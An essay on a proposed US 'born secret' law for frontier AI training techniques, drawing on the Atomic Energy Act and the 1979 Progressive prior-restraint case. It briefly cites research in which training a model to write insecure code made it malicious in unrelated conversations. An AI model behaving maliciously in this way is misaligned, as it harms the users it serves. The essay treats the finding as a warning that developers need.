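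The nearest equivalent to plutonium is computing power, but researchers need much less of it to discover a technique than to exploit one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of those innovations using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft treaty that Scher co-wrote would let anyone keep 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. Large training runs therefore serve a similar purpose to weapons tests, though companies can carry them out legally and for profit.

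AI techniques are also easier to copy than weapon designs. Scher describes algorithmic secrets as often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state. AI engineering also depends on tacit knowledge, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can push the frontier. But stolen training code is closer to a working process than to a blueprint, because another laboratory with enough chips can run it. If AI systems come to do most of the research, as Scher expects, the need for human skill will be less of an obstacle.

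Finally, AI techniques become outdated quickly. A bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, so a government has reason to guard the design for decades. An efficient training method loses its advantage as others improve, and Scher and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain each year implies that this happens fast. Individual techniques can still matter a lot. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

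### How long rivals take to catch up

Analysts disagree about how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In late November 2026, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

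Estimates of the lag between Chinese and American models differ partly because analysts measure it differently. Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare it with the next American model above it, the next one below, or a smooth line through all of them, and will get a different lag each time. The lag is also only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. A Chinese laboratory might know a technique but lack the chips to use it, or might reach the same score by a different method.

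Showing that a rival has reproduced an unpublished technique is difficult, because the first laboratory seldom reveals enough for a comparison. Reasoning models are probably the best recent case. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 without publishing how it trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored about 139, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. By the end of July 2025, seven months after the full o1's release, a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, had passed it. Rivals therefore reached similar performance within months, but this doesn't prove that they used the same training methods.

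Graphite research is an older example of scientists making the same discovery while keeping their work secret from each other. In January 1941 Fermi and Bothe, within two weeks of each other, burned graphite and measured the ash. Both found less absorption than the impurities should have caused. Szilard in New York and Hanle in Göttingen then both proposed that boron was escaping as vapour. In 2026 two American AI laboratories independently found weaknesses in cryptography.

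How long a technique stays secret depends as much on the number of competitors as on their quality, because the secret lasts only until the fastest of them rediscovers it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. If the first to rediscover a technique publishes it, as Chinese developers of open models often do, the others get it immediately.

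### An illustrative calculation

Suppose two laboratories have the same chips, and the methods known to both become three times as efficient each year. One laboratory then finds a technique that triples efficiency again, and keeps it secret. This gain equals one year of ordinary progress. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the rival can use the technique as soon as it discovers it.

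| | Rediscovery after 4 months | Rediscovery after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's efficiency just before rediscovery (start = 1) | 3^(4/12) ≈ 1.4 | 3^(18/12) ≈ 5.2 |
| Holder's efficiency at the same moment | 3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.3 | 3 × 5.2 ≈ 15.6 |
| Longest time by which the rival trails | 4 months | 12 months |

If the rival rediscovers the technique after four months, it reaches the holder's original level at that point. If rediscovery takes 18 months, the rival reaches that level at month 12 through ordinary progress. In that case it trails by a year for the first six months, then by less as rediscovery approaches. Keeping the secret four and a half times as long therefore gives at most three times the lead. A rival with three times as many chips would cancel the advantage in both cases.

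The real lead could be longer, since a laboratory needs time to train a new model with a technique it has just found. But the calculation gives the value of all secrecy, and a law would provide only part of that. Companies already hide valuable methods for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with o1. If that gives them a four-month lead, the law's benefit is only the time it adds. The extra time would have to come from fewer leaks, tighter security and silence from researchers who would otherwise have published, because an American law cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from finding the technique independently.

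### Detecting violations

Officials would also have to detect violations. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on frontier research, eight of them aimed at covert projects and 12 at organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Chips and data centres are the easiest to observe because they are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Inspectors could review all training code on the large clusters they already monitor, using automated tools that check for new methods while keeping the developer's other secrets private. A group that discovered a banned technique on a small hidden cluster would then have trouble using it on a large one.

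Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find them. He suggests paying informants, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Other methods on his list are less promising. For example, signed statements from employees that no banned work is going on would be cheap but would not stop a competent adversary.

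A born secret law would forbid disclosure, which is harder to detect than research. An engineer could break the law by sending a file or describing a method to a former colleague, and neither requires a data centre. The relevant measures on Scher's list apply inside laboratories: auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review of papers before publication, and secure rooms without personal telephones. These could catch a careless employee and deter others, but they would do little to stop someone who memorised the idea. Publication is easy to detect, but only after the technique has been disclosed.

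If an American official recognised a secret method in a Chinese paper, the official could not tell from the paper whether somebody had leaked the method or the Chinese researchers had rediscovered it. Scher guesses that criminalising the research itself across the signatory countries would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. A domestic secrecy law shouldn't be expected to have a similar effect, because laboratories could still do the research and foreigners could still publish it.

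### Why leak prosecutions are rare

The American government has prosecuted atomic spies, most famously Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom it charged under the Espionage Act. It has seldom brought criminal cases over nuclear secrets against people who were not working for a foreign power. Mishandling even an important secret can have mild consequences. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) recounts how Wheeler, a physicist, lost a classified document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington in January 1953. The FBI searched painstakingly for it. According to Physics Today, the only formal consequence for Wheeler was a letter of rebuke from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The case is only indirect evidence, since Wheeler lost the document and did not leak it, but an agency that depends on a few experts has an obvious reason not to put them on trial.

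The Atomic Energy Act makes prosecution difficult. The government must prove an outsider's state of mind and show that the information is Restricted Data, which can confirm to foreign readers that a leaked design is genuine. A conviction also cannot make published information secret again. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive* after newspapers printed a letter by Charles Hansen on the same subject as the magazine's article.

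Prosecutors would also have trouble proving where an AI technique came from, since several laboratories might have found it within months of each other. A defendant could point to the independent discoveries as evidence that the recipient needed no help. By the time of a trial, the technique might be obsolete or in common use, which would make a long sentence hard to justify to a jury.

### What a short delay is worth

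Defenders of secrecy can accept most of these points and still argue that a few months of secrecy are worth having. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually regulated technology after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration, for example, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think this may be too late for misaligned AI, because society might not recover from a mistake with a system more capable than any human. If a laboratory were close to building such a system, four months might be enough to finish a safety test or secure the weights against theft.

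Secrecy can also preserve a lead without any single secret lasting. If each technique stays secret for four months and the leading laboratory keeps finding new ones, its rivals stay about four months behind even though they eventually learn every technique. This is a reasonable argument for protecting the newest techniques, but it doesn't support copying the indefinite secrecy of Restricted Data, because a technique that every serious laboratory has already found gives nobody a lead.

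The reply fails if the leading laboratory uses the four months to build the dangerous system first. Scher himself expects that protecting algorithms would delay banned projects at the start but give no lasting assurance, and he puts it alongside controls on chips and research. A government would also have to decide when the dangerous threshold was near. Nobody can do that reliably in advance, so the government would probably have to keep techniques secret for years to have the extra months when they mattered.

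## Defining what is covered and who decides

Restricted Data are fairly easy to recognise because the definition refers to physical things. An atomic weapon is a device, and a chemist can identify plutonium or enriched uranium by measurement. A definition of secret AI techniques could not rely on physical things in this way. A method that makes a tutoring program cheaper to train will usually do the same for a model that designs pathogens, and an engineer cannot tell from the method which of them someone will build. The main options for Congress are to define the secret category by a list of topics, a minimum gain in efficiency, a minimum amount of computing power used in the research, or a dangerous capability that the technique makes possible.

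Five imaginary discoveries show how these definitions would differ in practice:

- A frontier laboratory finds a training algorithm that needs a tenth of the usual computing power.
- The same laboratory finds a data recipe, meaning a way of choosing, filtering and ordering training text, that saves as much.
- A safety team finds a way to train models to report their own mistakes, and the models also become better at long tasks.
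- A student with a few rented chips independently works out the laboratory's algorithm and posts it online.
- An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, finds a comparable algorithm overnight at the laboratory, and nobody has read its log yet.

A legislator who wanted to keep techniques from rivals would want the law to cover the algorithm, the data recipe and the agent's finding, since a rival could gain as much from each. They would probably want other developers to have the safety finding. The student is a harder case because, although the Atomic Energy Act deliberately covers independent discovery, a student can obey such a law only if they recognise that what they have found is secret.

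### A list of topics

A list of topics would most closely follow the Atomic Energy Act, and Article VIII of the draft treaty uses one. A drafter could start from categories that researchers already use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) sorts the 36 innovations it covers from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 into six groups: network design, data and the way software splits text into units, more efficient training steps, rules for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, methods for training across many chips, and changes to the training process.

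A statute that made "all data concerning" frontier AI techniques secret would cover algorithms, data recipes and agent logs. It would also cover much of what universities teach about machine learning, so a student could break the law by posting ordinary coursework.

Scher and colleagues narrow their list with the adverbs "significantly" and "dramatically", but give no numbers. An engineer would have to predict the size of an effect and then guess whether it was large enough to be covered. The treaty's research division could answer questions, but a born secret law would apply before anyone could ask. Criminal penalties based on such vague terms would also invite a constitutional challenge.

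Safety research is hard to separate from other AI research in a list of covered topics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, owes much to researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions. It also made models far more useful, and Barnett mentions it as an example of progress in training methods. A list that covered training methods would have made it secret. An exemption for safety research would be easy to abuse, because a laboratory can describe almost any improvement in training as making its models more reliable.

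### A minimum gain in efficiency

A numerical threshold looks more precise, and patent law has a precedent for one. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosing an invention described in a patent application. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2010 on a 1971 list that officials used to choose which applications to review. The list included solar cells more than 20% efficient and energy converters more than 70 to 80% efficient. Solar panels sold to households now exceed 20% efficiency, so the 1971 threshold would cover them today.

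Training methods are harder to measure than solar cells, which engineers can put through a standard test. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that f can depend heavily on C. It compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating from the paper's small models to the training runs of 2017 gave an estimated gain of about 77.

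If a law had made any technique with a tenfold gain secret, the transformer would have fallen below the threshold in a small experiment and above it in a larger one. A born secret law has to classify a finding when it is created, before anyone knows the gain at scale. A student who can afford only small tests might honestly measure a gain below the threshold.

The law would also have to name the older method against which new ones are compared. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and nonexistent relative to another. If Congress fixed the reference, ordinary progress would soon put the whole field over any threshold measured from it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The field would pass a tenfold gain in about 25 months at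 the low estimate and in less than seven at the high one. If the reference were instead the best current method, outsiders could not make the comparison, because laboratories keep their best methods secret.

A laboratory could also stay below the threshold by publishing its improvements one at a time. Most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain. Officials could not find the total by multiplying the published gains. For the changes that separate an LSTM from a modern transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Data recipes are even harder to measure, and the researchers left data selection out of their totals because the existing estimates, of at most a threefold gain, were too uncertain.

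A technique that produces a large gain for one company isn't always useful to a rival. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that some innovations may suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software.

### A minimum amount of research computing

Because chips are easier to track than ideas, a drafter might cover only findings that took a great deal of computing power to make. Such a law would leave students and most universities unaffected, but it would also miss many important discoveries. Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's sample needed negligible computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/250 of the level at which the draft treaty would start monitoring training runs. A single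 H100 chip working at half speed could complete them in about a day.

The threshold might cover more innovations in future. Among those that needed substantial computation, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028 if the trend continued. But his figures come from published papers, so they omit failed experiments, the work of closed laboratories and much of the later testing at scale. A statute would have to specify whether failed experiments count. It would also give laboratories a reason to use less computation. Barnett expects researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier.

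A more basic objection is that the same algorithm could be secret or publishable depending on how much computation was used to find it. If a laboratory used 10²⁴ operations and a student used 10¹⁹, the laboratory's description would be secret, but the student would be free to publish an identical one. The definition of Restricted Data avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who made the discovery or how.

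### A dangerous capability

A definition based on capability would follow most directly from the law's purpose. Congress could name certain abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, and make secret the techniques that give a model those abilities. For tests of finished models, Mark and Scher suggest borrowing the risk categories in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies, which they call incomplete but ready templates. However, evaluators can test whether a technique produces such abilities only after someone has trained a model with it.

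The law's scope would depend heavily on how it defined "enables." If a technique enables a capability whenever it contributes to it, the law would cover every general improvement in training, since cheaper training contributes to every capability. If the technique must be specific to the dangerous capability, the law would cover a recipe for training a model on pathogen data but not the general algorithms that supporters of secrecy most want to protect.

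A capability definition could also suppress warnings. Mark and Scher cite research showing that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Developers need this finding to avoid creating a malicious model by accident, but others could use it to make one deliberately.

### The definitions compared

| Discovery | List of topics | Tenfold efficiency gain | Large research computation | Dangerous capability |
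|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Covers it | Covers it once someone measures the gain at scale | Covers it only if the experiments were large | Misses it on a narrow reading |
| Data recipe | Covers it if the list includes data | Uncertain, because the gain is hard to measure | Covers it only if the experiments were large | Covers it only if the data teach a dangerous skill |
| Safety finding | Covers it wrongly | Covers it wrongly if the gain is large | Covers it wrongly if the experiments were large | Leaves it free, unless it describes how to create a danger |
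| Student's rediscovery | Covers it, with no warning to the student | May miss it, because small tests can understate the gain | Misses it | Misses it on a narrow reading |
| AI agent's finding | Covers it before anyone has read it | Misses it until someone measures the gain | Depends on which of the agent's experiments count | Misses it until someone trains and tests a model |
| Other things it catches wrongly | Teaching and routine research | Gains that only one company can use | Costly work of no value to a rival | Published warnings |
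| Other things it misses | New methods outside the listed topics | Small gains that add up | Cheap discoveries | General methods that make every model stronger |

Only the topic list applies at the moment of creation, as a born secret rule requires, but it covers far too much. The other definitions depend on facts that someone must establish later or, for research computing, on the researcher's budget. A more practical statute would combine the definitions by listing topics, requiring laboratories to report findings on those topics that seem to pass a threshold of efficiency or capability, and letting officials decide which findings to keep secret. The 1971 patent list worked similarly, since passing its 20% threshold only led to a review.

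Like Mark and Scher's scheme, such a law would extend ordinary classification to private research. Congress could require a laboratory to delay publishing a reported finding for a fixed period, such as 30 days, while officials decide whether to classify it. The rule would do little to stop a student from publishing a finding they never thought to report.

### Techniques that AI systems find

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention an author, so it would cover data produced by a machine as well as by a physicist. Congress had no reason to consider this in 1946. Today a secrecy law for AI would apply to a large and growing amount of research that people direct but machines carry out.

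Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that "leads" means the AI does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents worked on research and engineering at the same time.

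These figures have limits. *AI正自主制造下一代AI？* (胡, 2026) reports that laboratories have no common method for measuring this, and that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the raters may share the errors of the models they rate. Other evidence points in the same direction as the figures, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and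 attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research.

An AI agent's finding could be legally secret for days before any person knew of it. Under provisions like those of the Atomic Energy Act, nobody at the laboratory would commit a crime in that time, because the offences depend on what a person intended, knew or had reason to believe. But employees without clearances could open the agent's research log, and a cloud company might hold a copy. To comply with a strict born secret rule, the laboratory would have to treat every research log as secret until it had been screened. With tens of thousands of agents at work, AI systems would do most of the screening, and so would make the first decision about what the law covers.

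Congress could instead start the duty when a responsible employee recognises a finding. People could obey that rule, but it would reward a laboratory for not looking. The law would therefore also have to require laboratories to search the logs. Neither version deals well with discoveries outside the laboratories. A customer who asks a commercial model to speed up training code might receive a covered technique and have no reason to think it unusual.

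### Who rules on borderline cases

The Energy Department's procedure for private nuclear discoveries, which requires the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to rule personally, would be too slow for AI. An AI agency would need technical staff who could answer a laboratory's question within days. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. An agency could get to know many of these people, who are likely to ask such questions, but it would still have no contact with most students and independent programmers.

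At present, companies decide for themselves what would help a competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A secrecy agency would have to make a similar judgement, and could learn from how Anthropic made this one. But a company has a commercial reason to withhold too much, and an agency that relied on company experts would take on some of that bias.

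METR also had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed. An agency would have the same problem explaining borderline rulings, and researchers would learn little from rulings they couldn't read. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Congress could give an independent reviewer a similar right to report on the agency's decisions.

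### Why Congress must grant the power clearly

Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the major questions doctrine to research classification. The Supreme Court first decided a case mainly on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan that would have made coal plants cut their output or subsidise cleaner generation. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that a plan with such large effects on the energy market needed "clear congressional authorization". Mark and Scher point to the size of the AI industry, in which private investment passed $100 billion in 2024.

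They consider the Defense Production Act the most plausible existing source of power to order research withheld, but a weak one. The Act lets the president direct supplies towards national defence, so such an order would use a law for securing resources to restrict them instead.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) matters more once a statute exists, because it requires judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means. Courts used to accept an agency's reading if it was permissible. If the statute covered "training methods" and the agency ruled that a data recipe was one, a judge hearing a laboratory's challenge would owe the agency's view no deference. The judge could still give that view weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it was, but an agency that had to revise its views every few months would find it difficult to be consistent.

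Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still provide flexibility by expressly giving an agency the power to define a term, and courts then ask whether the agency stayed within that power. An AI law could list the main topics it covers, allow the agency to add or remove others, and state the limits on additions. Researchers would then lack the protection of a fixed definition like the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

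### How long a new rule would take

If the agency had to change its definition through normal rulemaking, the new definition would usually be out of date by the time it took effect. Mark and Scher list two reviews by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a comment period between them, and a clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. An agency needs this clearance when it asks ten or more people the same questions, as a reporting requirement for laboratories probably would.

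| Step | Usual length in days | With a long comment period |
|---|---|---|
| OMB review of the proposed rule | Up to 90 | Up to 90 |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 | 180 |
| OMB review of the final rule | Up to 90 | Up to 90 |
| Paperwork Reduction Act clearance | 268 | 268 |
| Total, one after another | 478 to 508 | 628 |

The totals assume that each OMB review takes the full 90 days. Mark and Scher give 208 days for the paperwork clearance, but the steps they list add up to 268, and the 60-day difference equals the time for OMB's own review. An agency could save time by running some steps at the same time, but the totals leave out the time to research and draft the rule and to answer the comments. In 508 days, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall about 4.6-fold at the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* and about 300-fold at the highest.

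Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt the agency from the Paperwork Reduction Act, from OMB review, and from the notice and comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. Rules on military or foreign affairs functions already need no public comment, and an agency can skip it for "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies had issued about a third of their rules without notice. But an express exemption from Congress would be safer for the agency, because courts read the good cause exception narrowly. One judge blocked the federal mask mandate for transport during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the health agency had misused the exception.

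The objection is that the public uses these procedures to check an agency's work. Outside researchers can use the comment period to explain that a proposed definition would cover their ordinary work. Without their comments, the agency would probably hear mostly from the large laboratories it dealt with every day. Patent secrecy is a discouraging precedent. FAS reported that the government had refused to release its current screening list under the Freedom of Information Act, and that the system continued without discernible outside review.

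Mark and Scher reply that hurried AI development is a greater danger than hurried rulemaking. Even if they are right, Congress could still provide for public comment. It could let a new definition take effect at once, require the agency to take comments afterwards, and have the definition lapse after six months unless the agency had answered them. Congress could also require the agency to publish the definition, even when individual rulings had to stay secret.

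### Release and expiry

The Energy Department keeps a record of its declassification decisions under section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, and the edition that Mark and Scher cite covers 1946 to January 2002. Officials released information to promote civilian nuclear power and to help verify arms control treaties, among other reasons. Physicists could readily work out much of this information themselves. The record does not include a total for what remains secret, so it cannot show what share officials have released.

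Declassification has been slow for Formerly Restricted Data, where the Energy and Defense Departments must agree. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, reported that the category still included information about nuclear depots that no longer existed. The category also delayed the release of other records, because the law requires officials to check historical files for both Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data before opening them. A similar rule for AI could require someone to search years of a laboratory's emails and code before historians or courts could see any of it.

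Aftergood also reported that Congress was about to let officials move some Formerly Restricted Data back into the stricter category, which was possible because both kinds were still secret. But an AI agency that released a technique by mistake could not make it secret again, so its officials would have a strong reason to delay releases.

A deadline would counter that tendency, unless officials routinely extended it. Secrecy orders on patents expire after a year unless the government renews them. According to FAS, 5,784 orders were in force at the start of the 2018 fiscal year. During the year, officials rescinded 77 of them and renewed the rest, almost 99%. They also imposed 85 new orders, 43 of them on private inventors. If they kept rescinding 77 a year, they would need about 75 years to clear the list, even if they added no new orders.

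An AI law would need a time limit on secrecy that officials could not routinely extend. For general training methods, Congress could end secrecy after 12 months, allow one six-month extension if a senior official gave specific reasons in writing, and require release as soon as a foreign laboratory published the method. These periods are illustrative, but they fit the evidence that rivals often reach similar performance within months. A method for enabling a model to design a biological weapon would justify a much longer term, because it would remain dangerous after other laboratories found it.

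A fixed expiry date for secrecy suits a law meant to keep techniques from rivals. A law meant to slow AI development everywhere would instead have to tie release to progress in safety, and officials would again have to decide when there had been enough progress.

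## The 1979 Progressive case

However Congress defined secret AI techniques, the government would sometimes have to ask a judge to stop someone from publishing them. The only test of this under the Atomic Energy Act began in March 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, to stop it from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, barred the magazine from printing it. The ban lasted six months, until a Madison newspaper published a letter on the same subject and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

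### The law on prior restraint

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges shut newspapers they considered malicious and scandalous. The Court said in passing that the presumption had exceptions. In wartime, for instance, the government could stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

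The Court returned to the question in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. It ruled for the newspapers six to three, but the majority agreed on little beyond the result, and all nine justices wrote separate opinions. Later litigants have relied heavily on Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. He accepted that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he voted against a restraint because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan set a stricter test, requiring proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea.

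Under Stewart's test, the government must show that the harm is nearly certain as well as grave. Some justices also pointed out that Congress had passed no law allowing an injunction against the newspapers. In the *Progressive* case, the government had such a law, section 232 of the Atomic Energy Act.

### How Morland worked out the design

Howard Morland was a freelance writer and former air force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university. He wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons. In a talk on the case, Morland (2005) said he had hoped to demystify the bomb by presenting it as an industrial product, and later to challenge the Atomic Energy Act in court.

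Morland began in January 1978 by asking a physics seminar at the University of Alabama whether anyone knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A student from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where a factory makes parts of the bomb, gave him an answer that proved partly right. Morland compared the drawings in two encyclopedias, one of which accompanied an article by Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive* gave him $500 for travel, and he took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's components. He also showed drawings to experts and noted their reactions. In November 1978 a veteran of the wartime bomb project, whom he met in Los Alamos, looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned something it lacked. Morland saw that he could combine the two drawings, and by December he had a diagram fit to publish.

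Morland never had access to classified documents, but the remark that solved the puzzle came from a man who had worked on nuclear weapons. The case is therefore an imperfect test of whether someone can create Restricted Data just by combining public facts.

A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who had for years challenged his graduate students to work out the secret. None had succeeded. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), a book by four physicists who helped the defence, recounts that Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article. When they rejected his advice, he gave the draft to the Energy Department.

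The editors then sent the department the final version on 27 February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages, which made up about a fifth of the text. The magazine's lawyer answered on 7 March that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Warren temporarily barred publication until he could hold a fuller hearing.

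### Whether the article revealed anything new

The government argued that the article was Restricted Data even if Morland had worked everything out himself. It also argued that Congress had accepted this reading of the Act by letting it stand for decades. In *'Born Classified'*, a newspaper column on the case, Goodale (1979) called the government's argument a unique theory for an injunction against the press.

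The government conceded that some of the article's contents were public, but said that Morland had added a core of unpublished information and connected concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The defence cited Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Heine*, an espionage case about a man who had sent Germany public information on the American aircraft industry. Hand had written that condensing and rearranging public information does not give a foreign country an unlawful advantage.

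Eminent scientists supported both sides. Among those supporting the government, Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist who advised it, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work on the wartime atomic bomb, also supported the government and thought the article would substantially speed up other countries' hydrogen bomb programmes.

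Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory who had never done weapons research, swore for the defence that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions within hours of seeing the diagram in Teller's encyclopedia article. Seven other physicists filed nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, called parts of Rosengren's affidavit misleading and wrong.

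In letters to Bethe after the injunction, Kidder maintained that a foreign study group would certainly find the relevant public articles and deduce the secret by reading them together. Bethe answered that they disagreed over whether to consider the articles separately or as a collection. A government that wanted the bomb would have good reason to collect them, which favours Kidder. But he was too certain, since Rathjens' students had an incentive to solve the problem and had failed.

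Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist critical of the government's case, wrote that the article did not contain nearly enough information to build a bomb, but conceded that it could shorten the time another country needed. The government quoted him in a secret brief.

Much of the argument took place in such secret filings, which only the judge and lawyers with security clearances could read. Morland and the editors chose not to seek clearances, so they could not see some of the evidence against them or discuss it with their own lawyers. In one secret affidavit, Rosengren and another government scientist charged that Morland must have had a lot of guidance from someone with access to classified designs. Morland heard of the charge and denied it, but he could not answer the analysis behind it. DeVolpi and colleagues think the charge had a strong psychological effect on the judge. When they later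 examined the government's analysis, they found nothing to justify the charge. They were not neutral, but Morland's story of the Los Alamos veteran suggests that he may have needed no help beyond one remark.

### How Judge Warren reasoned

Warren had to decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo until a full trial. The government therefore needed to show only that it would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked him to appoint independent experts. He refused, saying they would only add to the opinions on both sides, and relied on the written evidence.

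The judge first found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. Where the facts were public, he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise which ones mattered. He compared Morland to G. I. Taylor, a physicist who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. The comparison supports his point that public clues are not obvious to everyone, but it also helps the defence, because a country capable of building a hydrogen bomb would have physicists much better qualified than Morland.

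Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by letting it skip mistaken approaches. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, and he accepted that a bomb requires a large and sophisticated industry and that other countries might get one eventually. But he noted that only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test. He gave the example of a mistake by French physicists in the 1930s, who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of an equation. No nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He weighed the harm against the value of publication, and saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

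DeVolpi and colleagues dispute that last point, arguing that citizens could not judge official claims about test bans or the spread of weapons without independent scientists who understood the basic concepts and could publish them. Morland himself argued that the supposed secret was not secret, which he could hardly prove without printing it.

Warren gave three reasons why the 1971 Pentagon Papers decision did not protect the magazine. The Pentagon Papers were a history of events at least three years old, whereas the article described a current weapon. In 1971, the government had given no convincing reason why publication would harm national security, beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, in his view, Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear information.

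The second of these reasons understates what happened in 1971, since Stewart had accepted that some of the documents would do harm. The third, that the statute was the vital difference, is hard to reconcile with Warren's own conclusions of law, where he wrote that the danger was so great that he could have issued the injunction without any statute. Warren therefore left open whether Congress can make a restraint easier to obtain by passing a secrecy statute, or whether such a statute adds little to the power that courts already have in extreme cases.

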